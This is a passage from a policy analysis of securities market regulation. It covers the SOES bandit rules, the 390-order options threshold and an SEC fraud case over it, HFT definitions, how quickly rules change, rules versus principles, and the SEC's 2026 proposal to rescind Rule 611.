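The NASD never said how much trading was excessive. According to a 1996 SEC report, notes and testimony about a June 1990 meeting show that the NASD's Trading Committee had decided against a number and preferred a "you know it when you see it" standard. Even the NASD analysts who selected accounts for review had no objective test. The committee may have wanted to avoid telling traders where to stop, as the five-trade limit had done, but active investors who wanted to obey the rule could not tell how much trading it allowed.

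William Timpinaro, who traded through SOES, and several other customers and brokers sued the SEC for approving the 1991 rules. In *William Timpinaro, et al., Petitioners, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1993), the D.C. Circuit found that five of the seven factors had no clear meaning. "What makes a frequency 'excessive,' for example, is a mystery," the judges wrote, and a trader also had to guess how the NASD would weigh the factors. The SEC had not answered this objection in its brief.

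The court left the rule in force and told the SEC to consider whether the definition could be more precise, though the GAO later reported incorrectly that the court had found it unconstitutionally vague. The judges suggested numbers below which a trader would be safe, or above which a trader should expect the rule to apply. Such numbers would limit the guesswork to the cases in between, but the bandits would also know how much they could trade without risk.

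The judges also doubted that the exclusion would work. A separate SEC rule required market makers to honor their quotations by telephone. If they obeyed it, a trader who lost access to SOES could still phone in an order and trade at least once with a market maker who was slow to update a quotation. If they routinely refused such calls, as Timpinaro's side alleged, the exclusion would protect them only because they were breaking the law. The SEC's 1996 report found that many market makers had failed to honor their quotations.

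That report also shows that market makers had largely written the definition. Between 1987 and 1994, 39 of the Trading Committee's 49 members came from firms that made markets. So did 36 of the 39 members of the market surveillance committee, and none came from a firm known for SOES trading. The market makers were choosing which of their opponents could use the system. They had a real grievance, since the bandits profited largely at their expense, but they also had a reason to define a professional as broadly as the SEC would allow.

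Some market makers sorted traders privately by programming their computers to change a quotation after a SOES trade only when the order came from a firm on their own list. They called these programs "bandit systems". The 1991 rules also allowed private sorting. They gave a market maker 15 seconds after each SOES trade to update its price before it had to trade again, but let it waive the delay for brokers with which it had an agreement. The D.C. Circuit upheld the waiver, reasoning that such brokers had presumably promised not to take advantage of outdated prices.

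A private list needs no general definition, so a trader has no published threshold to stay under. A firm on the list also has no rule to cite if it objects.

### Smaller orders for everyone

The NASD withdrew its definition of a professional in December 1993, partly because it had done little to limit the bandits' use of SOES. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Arthur Levitt*, Levitt (1993) told the other SEC commissioners that the replacement dealt with "trading activity rather than the status of an individual trader's account". From January 1994, the largest SOES order fell from 1,000 shares to 500, and a market maker had to fill two such orders instead of five. A market maker whose quote was 25 cents behind the market could now lose $250 before it could catch up, instead of $1,250.

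The bandits could not avoid the limit by relabeling themselves, because it applied to everybody. Harris and Schultz (1997), in *The importance of firm quotes and rapid executions*, studied the 20 largest Nasdaq stocks and found that SOES trading fell sharply. The limit also hurt the investors SOES was meant to serve. An investor who wanted 800 shares could no longer use the system, because an older rule against splitting large orders prohibited sending the order in two parts.

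The change reduced the trading but had no proven benefit for investors. Market makers had argued that losses to bandits forced them to widen their spreads. The NASD told the SEC that spreads had narrowed under the new limits, although it had presented data at a meeting in May 1994 showing that they had not. In March 1995 the SEC let the maximum order return to 1,000 shares because the NASD had not justified the new limits.

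By then wide spreads had also been attributed to market makers' unwritten convention of quoting most Nasdaq stocks only in even eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between the best bid and offer at 25 cents or more. In 1997 new SEC rules made market makers display their customers' limit orders. Studies cited by the GAO found that spreads narrowed by about a third in the first stocks affected, which left less profit in a quick purchase and sale. SOES's share of Nasdaq volume fell from 7.7% in January 1997 to 4.6% in February 1998. The GAO also attributed the decline to better software at the market makers and the growth of electronic venues that day traders could use instead.

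### 390 orders a day

US options exchanges later used a numerical threshold to divide customers into two classes. To attract ordinary investors, the exchanges gave them priority over professionals at the same price, along with lower fees and higher rebates. Brokers and market makers were easy to exclude from these benefits because they had to register. But some unregistered customers traded as much as a professional firm, so the exchanges used the threshold to separate them from ordinary investors.

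The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2016), which settled a case against five people and companies, explains which customers count as "professionals." A customer who places an average of more than 390 orders a day in listed options during any calendar month counts as a professional for the whole next quarter. Orders count even if they never trade. The threshold equals one order a minute over the six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

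This definition is precise, but its cutoff is abrupt. In a month with 21 trading days, a customer can place 8,190 orders and keep every advantage, but a customer who places one more loses those advantages for three months. The limit is also an average, so a trader could send 8,000 orders on one day and hardly any on the others. A professional who places a few very large orders stays far below it.

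Traders can also exploit the delay between the count and its consequence. A customer who exceeds the limit in one quarter keeps the more favorable "customer" label until the quarter ends. If the account then sits idle for three months, it regains that label. A trader with two accounts could alternate between them and always have one labeled "customer". To prevent this, the exchanges required brokers to add together the orders from every account with the same beneficial owner, the person who actually controls an account or shares in its profits.

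Behruz Afshar, an options trader in Chicago, got around that requirement by concealing who owned the second account. He already traded through a company called Fineline. In December 2010 he set up another company, Makino, with his twin brother Shahryar and their friend and broker, Richard Kenny. They told Kenny's firm, Lightspeed, that Shahryar alone owned Makino, but Behruz ran both companies and the three men split the profits. Their traders switched from one company's account to the other's at the end of each quarter.

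| Month | Fineline's label | Fineline's orders per day | Makino's label | Makino's orders per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Customer | 4,345 | Professional | 4 |
| November 2011 | Customer | 3,663 | Professional | 0.1 |
| December 2011 | Customer | 3,816 | Professional | 0 |
| January 2012 | Professional | 21 | Customer | 4,625 |
| February 2012 | Professional | 0.8 | Customer | 5,009 |
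| March 2012 | Professional | 0.55 | Customer | 4,874 |

The group exceeded the limit by a factor of at least nine every month, yet nearly all of its orders carried the customer label. The men followed a routine each time they switched accounts. In late December 2011, for example, Kenny asked Lightspeed for new passwords to the Makino account and said that only Shahryar would use them. The group then moved the trading money to Makino, passing some of it through a company that Kenny owned so that the two accounts would not appear connected. In March he checked that Fineline was about to regain the customer label, and the traders moved back.

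The scheme saved them more than $2 million in exchange fees over about two years. It also put their orders ahead of orders from customers who had accepted the professional label.

They found another use for the labels on the exchange PHLX. On October 31, 2012, the best bid for a General Electric option was 6 cents and the best offer was 8 cents. Kenny placed 24 hidden orders to sell ten contracts each at 7 cents, each of which had to trade in full or not at all. He then displayed an order to buy a single contract at 7 cents, which was too small to trade with any of them. A market-making firm's algorithm joined the new bid with an order for 130 contracts, which was meant to wait in the queue and earn a rebate. Instead, the order traded immediately with 13 of the hidden orders, and the firm paid a fee while Kenny's side was due the rebate. Two minutes later, Kenny canceled the single-contract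 order.

The hidden orders came from the customer account because PHLX charged professionals, but not customers, for canceling such orders. The bait came from the professional account. The SEC presumed that Kenny had made the same choice in an earlier trade partly because a professional order had lower priority and was less likely to be filled. This spoofing brought in more than $204,000 in rebates. It stopped when PHLX ended maker-taker pricing for customer orders in January 2013.

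The SEC brought charges in December 2015 and settled them the following June. The three men agreed to pay about $1.9 million in total, less than the fees and rebates they had gained. The SEC also barred Behruz and Kenny from the securities industry. None of the men admitted or denied the findings.

The fraud consisted of false statements about who owned Makino. By late 2012, Behruz was tired of adding up everyone's orders and was planning an arrangement that wouldn't need those statements. Each trader would form a separate company and keep its order count below 390, while Fineline lent them money and took a share of their gains. He hoped Fineline would then have no beneficial ownership to report. That was doubtful, since the SEC treated his control of Makino and his share of its profits as signs of ownership. But the plan shows how a numerical limit encourages one large trading business to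 split into several small ones that each pass the test. The exchange then has to decide how much two companies may share before they count as one.

### Defining a high-frequency trader

Rules for high-frequency traders have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Woodward (2017) found in *The Need for Speed* that US and European authorities still described these firms differently. The SEC lists typical features, such as co-location and very short holding periods, but none is strictly required. An international body of securities regulators described high-frequency trading as a set of tools that firms use for many strategies.

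A research report can describe a class of firms by listing typical features, but a law that imposes duties on the class has to define who is in it. The obvious measure is the number of messages a firm sends. Suppose a law applied to any firm that sent more than 1,000 messages a second. A sniper sending 1,500 could divide them between two companies, as Behruz Afshar planned to do with his traders. An honest market maker that had to update hundreds of option prices whenever a stock moved would find this much harder, because it has to manage the risk of all its quotations together. The law could therefore cover the market maker and miss the sniper.

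The European Union made high-frequency trading a legal category in MiFID II. Martins Pereira (2020), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets*, argues that this was a mistake because the law puts heavy requirements on every firm in the category, although some of their strategies are riskier than others. Martins Pereira also argues that the law defines algorithmic trading too narrowly, because legislators wrongly assumed that some of the simpler programs that carry out investors' orders were less dangerous and left them out.

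Martins Pereira would abolish the category and apply the necessary rules to all firms that trade with their own money and connect to the market without an intermediary. This test would be harder to evade than one that counts messages, because a firm can easily split its orders among several companies but can leave the proposed class only by giving up the direct connection that a fast trader needs to compete. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as direct, since a firm can also send orders through a broker's systems with very little delay.

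## How long rule changes took

The NASD needed about three years to close the gap in its 1988 definition of a professional trader. Other rule-makers have acted within weeks, and some have never acted. Five dates make it possible to compare them:

- First use is when traders began to use the exploit.
- Official notice is the earliest known date when a regulator treated the practice as a possible problem.
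- End of use is when the exploit stopped being available.
- The change in written rules is when the rule-maker approved new text, even if nobody had to follow it until later.
- The penalty is when a regulator fined someone.

In the table, a blank cell means the date is unknown or there is no interval to calculate. "None" means the event had not happened by December 2026, or by the date in the cell if it gives one.

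| Case | First use | Official notice | End of use | Change in written rules | Penalty | Notice to rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide Not Slide | May 2009 | July 2011 | None by January 2015 | October 2014 | January 2015 | 3 years 3 months |
| PrimaryPegPlus | June 2010 | | March 2011 | None needed | January 2015 | |
| Flash orders in stocks | Early 2006 | August 2009 | September 2009 at Nasdaq and BATS | None | None | |
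| Access fee cap | | By June 2014 | None | September 2024, to apply from November 2027 | None | At least 10 years 3 months |
| IEX's quote formula | | | None | Eight times, August 2016 to May 2026 | None | |
| NYSE Arca order types | | June 2014 | | September 2014 | None | 3 months |

The last three cases have no starting date because collecting rebates, sniping and using complicated orders are broad practices that grew gradually. The June 2014 dates come from the speech *Enhancing Our Equity Market Structure*, in which White, then the SEC's chair, named rebates as a source of conflicts of interest for brokers and asked exchanges to review their order types. The Trade dates Direct Edge's flash program to early 2006.

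Traders used Hide Not Slide for almost five and a half years before the exchanges' rules described it correctly. The formal procedure took little of that time. Direct Edge began sending draft corrections to SEC staff in July 2011 but did not file one for EDGX until July 11, 2014. The SEC approved it 110 days later. As the SEC pointed out, the exchanges could have filed at any time.

UBS withdrew PrimaryPegPlus after nine months, but the penalty came almost four years after that, so the case could be called either fast or slow. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, called the delay scandalous in Bloomberg's *SEC Pokes Hole in Argument It's Too Slow to Get Grip*. He counted more than six years, starting in 2008, when UBS began accepting other illegal sub-penny orders.

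### Changes an exchange can make itself

A trading venue's operator controls its software, so it can switch off a feature without waiting for anyone. Nasdaq and BATS filed their flash order programs in May 2009 and ended them on September 1. In a statement quoted in Finextra's *Direct Edge CEO hits back over flash orders* (2009), Nasdaq said the SEC's process would be slow but an exchange could act on its own.

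An operator that can fix a problem quickly may still choose to wait. In May 2010 UBS found a coding error that was sending illegal sub-penny orders to its dark pool, and fixed it within a few weeks. But it left another defect in place for months, in an older trading system that it planned to replace. When a compliance officer asked for a fix in March 2010, a colleague proposed waiting two months for the new system. The replacement was late, and on one day in July the old system sent more than 17,000 sub-penny orders to other venues. According to the SEC, the problem continued until at least September.

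An exchange must file any change to its written rules, but many small amendments take effect without a prior SEC vote. IEX has used this route for most changes to its formula for predicting when a price is about to move. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2024) lists changes in 2016, 2017 and 2018, the addition of a second formula in 2022, and the extension of that formula to D-Limit orders in 2023. IEX revised the second formula in April 2024 and retired the first in early 2025. In May 2026 it added its own best prices to the data the formula uses, according to PolicyRisk's *IEX Fine-Tunes Math Rule for Smoother Stock Quote Handling* (2026). IEX made these eight changes in less than ten years, about 17 months apart on average.

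The second formula also adjusts itself between filings. It applies nine tests to quotations from other exchanges, such as whether a bid has just disappeared. Each test has a score for each stock, which starts the day at 0.50. Whenever a test predicts a price change, IEX multiplies the test's score by 0.94, then adds 0.06 if the prediction proves correct. A test can trigger a price adjustment only while its score is above a fixed threshold.

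Suppose the threshold for one test is 0.40. Four wrong predictions in a row would reduce its score from 0.50 to 0.47, 0.44, 0.42 and then 0.39, which would switch the test off. IEX would keep scoring the test while it was off. If the next prediction was right, the score would rise to 0.43 and the test would switch on again. The formula can therefore respond to a change in trading during the day, but changing the scoring method requires a filing.

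Until its April 2024 amendment, IEX counted a prediction as correct only if the price moved within two milliseconds. It found that some correct predictions took longer to come true, for example because a large reserve order had to trade in full before the price could move, so it extended the limit to one second. IEX filed the amendment on April 12, based on market data that ran to the end of March.

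NYSE Arca also moved quickly when it removed order types. In a speech on June 5, 2014, White asked exchanges to review their order types. SEC staff sent a letter to the chief executive of NYSE Arca's parent company on June 20, according to a footnote in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2015). The exchange filed its proposal a week after the letter, and the Federal Register published the approval on September 4, 91 days after the speech. Nobody had objected, and the exchange itself had chosen what to remove. It filed a second round of removals in February 2015.

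### Why the SEC takes longer

The SEC has a deadline for deciding on exchange proposals but no general deadline for finishing its own. In 2009, it gave the public 60 days to comment on a proposed ban on flash orders, and the proposal is apparently still unresolved 17 years later.

Before the SEC can adopt a rule for the whole market, it has to publish a proposal, consider the comments and analyze the economic effects. An error at any of these stages gives opponents a reason to sue. The SEC spent more than two years on its fee experiment before a court struck it down.

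A court upheld the SEC's lower access fee cap about 13 months after the SEC adopted it, but exchanges do not have to comply until more than two years after the ruling. The SEC's own extensions therefore account for more of the delay than the lawsuit does.

The SEC granted the latest extension because firms already had so much other work scheduled for 2026. The securities industry's trade association had warned that exchanges, brokers and clearing firms would have to change their order handling, data and billing systems at the same time, often in the same code and with the same staff. Exchanges that profit from the existing fees also supported a delay, but the warning may still be right.

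A change of leadership can slow a rule further or reverse it. The SEC unanimously adopted the lower cap under one chair, and less than two years later another chair, Paul Atkins, told staff to reconsider it. Atkins also called the much older Rule 611 "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*.

### Mary Jo White's agenda

White's speech provides a rough test of these explanations because she announced many changes on one day and assigned them to different bodies. Some of the changes were new, and others were already under way.

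| What White wanted | Who had to act | Result | Time since the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review of order types | Exchanges | SEC approved NYSE Arca's first removals by September 2014 | 3 months |
| Stricter technology rules for exchanges and large trading systems | SEC | Adopted November 2014 | 5 months |
| An expert advisory committee | SEC | Announced January 2015 | 7 months |
| An experiment with wider ticks for small companies | SEC and exchanges | Approved May 2015, began October 2016 | 11 months to approval |
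| Public information about how dark pools work | SEC | Adopted July 2018 | 4 years 1 month |
| Reports to large investors on where brokers send their orders | SEC | Adopted November 2018 | 4 years 5 months |
| An end to an exception from FINRA membership | SEC | Narrowed August 2023 | 9 years 2 months |
| Registration of more fast trading firms as dealers | SEC | Adopted February 2024, struck down November 2024 | 9 years 8 months to adoption |
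| A rule against aggressive trading in unstable markets | SEC | Never adopted | |

The five months for the technology rules understate how long the SEC worked on them, since it had proposed them in March 2013 and staff were already finishing them when White spoke. Work on the tick experiment had also begun by then. The SEC completed none of the other new rules in the table before White left office in January 2017.

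Her successor, Jay Clayton, completed the two disclosure rules, which mainly required brokers and dark pools to publish or report information. The next chair, Gary Gensler, completed the two measures meant to bring more trading firms under direct supervision. One, the dealer rule, lasted nine months before a federal judge in Texas decided that it exceeded the SEC's powers.

The comparison fits the view that exchanges can act faster than the SEC, but doesn't prove it, because White asked exchanges to review their own products and left the SEC with the measures that trading firms were most likely to fight. Anyone could probably have dropped a little-used order type quickly. Comparing the SEC's own rules is more informative because the same agency made them. The SEC took about twice as long to extend its supervision as to require disclosure.

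### Kane's cycle of avoidance

The economist Edward Kane described a repeating pattern in financial regulation that he called the regulatory dialectic. A regulator imposes a rule, firms find ways to avoid it, and the regulator responds with another rule, which firms also try to avoid. Kane developed the idea from the late 1970s in work on American banking, where the government limited the interest banks could pay on savings. When inflation rose, other firms offered money market funds, which paid savers more because the limits did not cover them. Congress decided in 1980 to phase out the limits.

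Kane argued that private firms usually adapt faster than governments, and that lightly regulated firms adapt faster than closely regulated ones. Regulators therefore spend much of their time responding to practices that firms have already used for years.

Hide Not Slide fits this description well. Direct Edge introduced it about two years after Regulation NMS took effect in 2007, and more than five years passed before the written rules described it. Unlike in Kane's usual pattern, the SEC approved the order type instead of restricting it.

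The other cases fit less well into a comparison of how long rule changes took. Nasdaq and BATS dropped flash orders without a new rule. PrimaryPegPlus violated an existing rule, so the SEC did not need to write a new one. IEX has revised its formula so often that it is hard to tell whether the traders or the exchange adapted first.

Kane's distinction between private firms and governments is also hard to apply to an exchange, which is both a business and a regulator. IEX gains customers when it improves protection against snipers, so it has a commercial reason to revise its rules quickly. Direct Edge earned money from the orders that Hide Not Slide attracted, and took three years to turn its drafts into a filing. Both were private firms that could file rule changes, so how quickly they responded seems to have depended on more than who had that power.

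### Azzutti's timeline

Azzutti's *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* (2025) compared the dates of advances in trading technology with the dates of financial regulation. It divided the technology into three generations: older rule-based programs, early machine learning, and today's deep learning systems. Azzutti found that regulation consistently came later than the technology, and that the gap was widest about a decade after the EU's last major reforms, MiFID II and the market abuse rules.

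Azzutti himself calls this history "somewhat simplistic". A timeline of major reforms would leave out all eight revisions of IEX's formula. It would also count the lower access fee cap as a 2024 response, although exchanges can still charge the old maximum. A long gap after a major reform does not prove that the old law has failed, because a broad ban on market manipulation can cover technology invented later.

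The six cases in the first table support Azzutti's general point that written rules tend to follow a practice rather than anticipate it. They cannot confirm that the gap between the two is growing, because there are too few cases, they overlap in time, and only Hide Not Slide has both a known first use and a later change in its written rules.

### Exploits that nobody recorded

Kane, Azzutti and the table all rely on practices that someone eventually noticed, so the average delay they suggest could be far too short. Suppose traders begin using ten exploits on the same day. Regulators discover five after one year, and the other five are still running unnoticed after ten. The public record would show an average of one year to discovery, but the true average would be at least five and a half years.

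The opposite error is also possible, because an exchange that notices an exploit and fixes its software the next morning may have no reason to tell anyone. The record would then contain mainly problems that lasted long enough to attract an investigator or a journalist. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the intervals describe the known cases and cannot provide an average for all exploits.

### The case for waiting

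White defended a slow approach to fundamental changes by arguing that the market was working well for most investors. Institutional investors paid over 10% less to execute large orders in 2013 than in 2006, and spreads were as narrow as they had ever been. She acknowledged that these benefits had not reached every part of the market, and that different rules might have made it better still. But a hurried reform could put these gains at risk to fix a problem regulators did not yet understand.

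The NASD's 1994 limits on SOES orders hurt ordinary investors and had no proven benefit. Slow procedure can help prevent rules like these, but it also delays the repeal of bad rules. If Atkins is right that Rule 611 was a mistake, the SEC took 21 years just to propose removing it.

Some exploits end before a regulator has decided what to do. Nasdaq and BATS stopped offering flash orders while the SEC was still considering a ban. In Marketplace's *Wall St. preemptively halts flash orders* (2009), the author David Leinweber said the two exchanges would look better if they stopped before the SEC made them. Justin Schack, of the brokerage Rosenblatt Securities, said they had less reason than Direct Edge to defend the practice, because they had offered flash orders only reluctantly after Direct Edge used them to win customers. But BATS said it might bring flash orders back in some form if the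 SEC did not ban them.

Publicity had much less effect on Hide Not Slide. The Wall Street Journal explained the order type to a general audience in 2012, with a cartoon, according to ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015), but it was still the default on EDGA more than two years later. No ban was pending, and the exchange had little reason to give up the orders that Hide Not Slide attracted.

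## Whether written rules gave way to principles

Rule-makers have a reason to write principles when rules are slow to change. A general duty to act fairly can cover an exploit that nobody foresaw without being amended. But traders want to know what the duty requires before they act, and a program can't follow an instruction to be fair until someone turns it into numbers.

### Kaplow's cost comparison

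Legal theorists usually call a principle a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. Kaplow treated the amount of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be one line long and a standard can involve a dozen considerations.

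Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use because people have to predict how they apply and a court has to settle each dispute. Rules therefore make more sense for conduct that happens often.

Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and almost nothing to apply. A standard costs $100,000 to write, plus $50,000 each time someone has to decide whether a practice meets it. The costs are equal at 18 decisions, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

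A rule is not necessarily better than a standard when an automated optimizer repeats an act millions of times. A regulator applying a standard can judge the strategy behind the orders instead of each order, and a single decision may cover ten million of them.

The optimizer also makes rules more expensive, because it finds gaps that the rule-maker then has to close. Suppose traders develop 40 strategies that need a decision. The standard now costs $2.1 million, while the rule still costs $1 million if its text deals properly with all 40. If two exploit gaps and each amendment costs another $1 million, the rule's total rises to $3 million. Repeated decisions therefore favor a rule, but each gap that needs an amendment reduces that advantage. Neither total includes the harm an exploit does before anyone stops it.

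A standard is also harder to search for loopholes. A firm can test a one-cent tick rule by sending an order and seeing whether the exchange accepts it. But it may have to wait years for a regulator's objection to learn whether a strategy is "fair", and the lack of an objection does not mean the regulator approves. The firm's program therefore gets little feedback, though the firm keeps the profit in the meantime.

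### How principles harden

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, compared three ways of telling a broker to carry out customers' orders promptly. Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, was studying the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator.

| Type of requirement | Black's example | How a firm might get around it |
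|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | Combine small orders until they reach 10,000 |
| Detailed rule | The same deadline, with definitions and a list of exceptions | Find a case that the definitions miss |
| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Argue about what is fair |

Black argued that more precise wording makes the law more certain only up to a point, because every added condition creates new gaps and possible contradictions. Lawyers often overlook this limit. Certainty depends on whether firms and regulators share an understanding of the text. Black recommended using principles and detailed rules together, so that the principles cover the gaps.

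The FSA used principles in this way against an automated trading strategy. Five traders in Citigroup's London office developed a program that sent sell orders to several European bond markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed. Nobody had foreseen the strategy, and it broke no specific rule. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took its £9.96 million profit. It relied only on two principles, which required firms to act with due care and manage their risks. Both principles concern how a bank runs its business, so the FSA did not need a rule against the trades.

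A principle can become much like a detailed rule even if its text doesn't change. The London Stock Exchange's junior market had no written minimum for the proportion of a company's shares available to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. The FSA explained its principle of treating customers fairly through six goals, case studies and many speeches, which compliance staff searched for hints. Consultants then sold similar compliance systems to many firms. The FSA had only eleven main principles, but its handbook was still several thousand pages long.

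If a regulator punishes every mistaken reading of a principle, firms will demand exact rules to protect themselves, but if it rarely punishes anyone, they may stop taking the principle seriously. Black also warned that firms might treat compliance as a business risk and weigh the profit from a doubtful practice against the likely penalty.

Automated trading should speed up this hardening of principles into rules. Suppose a principle prohibits sending an exchange excessive messages. A firm's engineers have to give the program a limit, perhaps 500 a second, and the program will use all 500 whenever that is profitable. The firm has written its own prescriptive rule, which other firms and the public can't see. A regulator may later decide that 500 was too many.

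Black therefore distinguished a formal principle, which appears in the rulebook, from how a regulator supervises firms in practice. British Columbia never brought into force the principles-based securities law it passed in 2004, but its regulator changed how it supervised firms anyway. The American and British accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of the energy company Enron were almost identical on paper and differed mainly in how people applied them.

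Principles-based regulation was popular with politicians on both sides of the Atlantic until the financial crisis. Black returned to the subject in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010), asking what role such regulation could still have.

### Regulation Automated Trading

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, later chose principles over Regulation Automated Trading, a detailed plan it had proposed for trading firms in December 2015. The plan would have required firms that used algorithms to trade their own money to register and follow a set of risk controls, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The most disputed provision would have let the CFTC demand a firm's source code without a subpoena.

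The proposal required separate risk controls at the trading firm, the broker that cleared its trades and the exchange. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting in June 2016 and received 19 more letters, all expressing concern. In November 2016 it reduced the three levels of control to two and revised the provisions on source code. It then received another 27 letters, in many of which commenters complained that the rules were still too prescriptive.

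In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to abandon the plan. In a statement included in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), its chairman, Heath Tarbert, said the proposal would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015. By 2020 futures trading had grown by more than 50%, and computing power had increased greatly. Tarbert also argued that exchanges understood the risks on their own systems better than the CFTC did.

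The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), requires exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to check every electronic order before it can be executed, and to notify the CFTC promptly of any significant disruption. An exchange can comply by adopting rules and controls "reasonably designed" for these purposes.

Tarbert said this was not light regulation, because the CFTC could examine exchanges, reject their rule changes, bring enforcement cases or revoke their licenses. But Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the principles, believed that every exchange already had suitable controls and that the new text merely codified them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020) reported that Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented, asking whether anything would change.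 A dissent in the Federal Register (2020) pointed out that an existing regulation, also a principle, already required exchanges to have controls against price distortions and market disruptions.

Detailed rules had therefore never been in force, and the CFTC kept its existing approach. Its decision was also partly a choice not to regulate, because many trading firms avoided registration and the source code requirement, and the new principles put no equivalent duty on them.

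Those firms still face detailed limits, such as caps and charges on messages, but the exchanges write them. Futures exchanges can usually change such limits within ten business days, which answers Tarbert's objection to a frozen list. The exchanges also earn money from the firms they restrict.

### Detailed standards in Europe

The European Union adopted detailed rules for algorithmic trading, an approach the CFTC had rejected. MiFID II applied from January 2018, and technical regulations spell out its requirements. Trading firms must test their algorithms, review their systems every year and be able to cancel all their orders at once. They must reject orders that exceed limits on price, value or size. Exchanges must be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second that they recorded in the previous five years. High-frequency traders' clocks must be accurate to within 100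 microseconds.

A firm can qualify as a high-frequency trader by sending an average of at least two messages a second in a single stock or other instrument, or four across an exchange. These thresholds are low, so a firm would find it hard to stay below them and still compete on speed.

Some of the law's time limits are long enough for a fast program to do damage. A firm's monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem, and a program sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before then. Limits on individual orders are supposed to stop the worst of them earlier. Firms largely set those limits themselves, so even this detailed law leaves important choices to them.

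The EU also added examples of algorithmic conduct to its general ban on market manipulation. Martins Pereira would remove them, arguing that algorithmic trading has not significantly increased the risk of manipulation and that the examples cast suspicion on ordinary strategies. The thesis still praises the European rules as comprehensive and proportionate, and recommends small changes instead of a new system.

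Later reviews have kept that system. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority found no fundamental problem with it. A 2024 amendment to MiFID II required exchanges to publish more about when and how they halt trading, and required the authority to write further standards on the subject. It also abolished two sets of reports on how well venues and brokers executed orders, but kept brokers' general duty to get the best result for customers.

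Tarbert's warning about a frozen list partly applies here, because the main technical standards date from 2016 and 2017. But a requirement to test a program or be able to shut it down becomes obsolete more slowly than a specific number. While Regulation Automated Trading was still pending, Woodward recommended combining parts of the American and European approaches.

### The proposal to drop Rule 611

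The SEC's proposal of June 11, 2026 would go further than the CFTC's decision by removing detailed rules that have been in force for almost 20 years. It would rescind Rule 611, which prevents a venue from trading at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, and Rule 610(e), which restricts locked and crossed markets.

Its main complaint is that Rule 611 helps unnecessary exchanges survive. Brokers must take account of an exchange whenever it displays the best price, so they pay for its connections and data even if they seldom want to trade there. Eight exchanges traded US stocks in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006. By June 2026 there were 17, and three more had approval to open.

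An older fix may have added to the problem. When the SEC replaced the data revenue formula that had encouraged trade shredding, it allocated about half the revenue according to quotations. Critics say this now subsidizes exchanges that quote but rarely trade. In June 2026 the exchanges proposed limiting how much each could earn from quoting compared with trading.

The SEC also says that Rule 611 failed to encourage people to display their orders. Between early 2015 and mid-2025, the share of stock trading against hidden orders rose from 16.0% to 30.7% on the median exchange. Off-exchange trading now regularly exceeds half of all volume. Displayed orders therefore accounted for a smaller share of trading while Rule 611 was in force, but these trends don't show that the rule caused the decline. Rule 611 has always allowed private venues to match the best displayed price without displaying anything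 themselves.

Large investors object more specifically that Rule 611 can raise the total price of a large order. Suppose an investor wants 1,000 shares. One exchange offers 100 at $10.00 and another offers 1,000 at $10.01. Rule 611 requires the investor to buy the 100 cheaper shares before the others or at the same time. The total is $10,009 if the other 900 are still available at $10.01. But if sellers notice the small trade and raise their price to $10.02, the total is $10,018, compared with $10,010 for buying all 1,000 at $10.01.

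On Rule 610(e), the SEC argues that traders now have enough data and fast enough connections to deal with locked markets themselves. Allowing locks could also make prices more informative and remove the need for some complex orders.

### What best execution would have to do

If the SEC rescinds Rule 611, customers would depend more on their brokers' duty of best execution. The SEC has described this as a duty to trade on the most favorable terms reasonably available under the circumstances. The duty comes from the general law on agents and the ban on securities fraud. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization, also has a rule requiring "reasonable diligence" in finding the best market.

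The duty of best execution is older than Rule 611 and already requires more. In 2005, the SEC said that obeying the trade-through rule did not by itself satisfy best execution, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). A broker has to consider speed and the chance of completing an order as well as price. In the 1,000-share example, the broker could reasonably buy everything at $10.01 if it expected the small trade to alert other sellers.

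The customer would find that decision hard to check. A computer can detect a Rule 611 violation by comparing the trade with the best displayed price, but checking best execution requires someone to estimate what would have happened if the broker had sent the order elsewhere. A broker that wanted a rebate from the $10.01 exchange could give the same explanation as one protecting its customer.

Best execution also protects fewer people than Rule 611 does. Rule 611 protects the seller who displayed 100 shares at $10.00 by preventing other venues from trading at worse prices while that offer is available. Under best execution, the buyer's broker has no duty to that seller. A firm trading with its own money has no customer, so it owes best execution to nobody, although it would normally want the cheaper shares anyway.

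Rescission would leave the existing best execution principle in place without strengthening it. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal for its own, more detailed best execution rule. Rescission could be a move toward principles or only deregulation, depending on what the SEC and FINRA require of brokers afterwards and how they enforce it.

### Objections and requests for guidance

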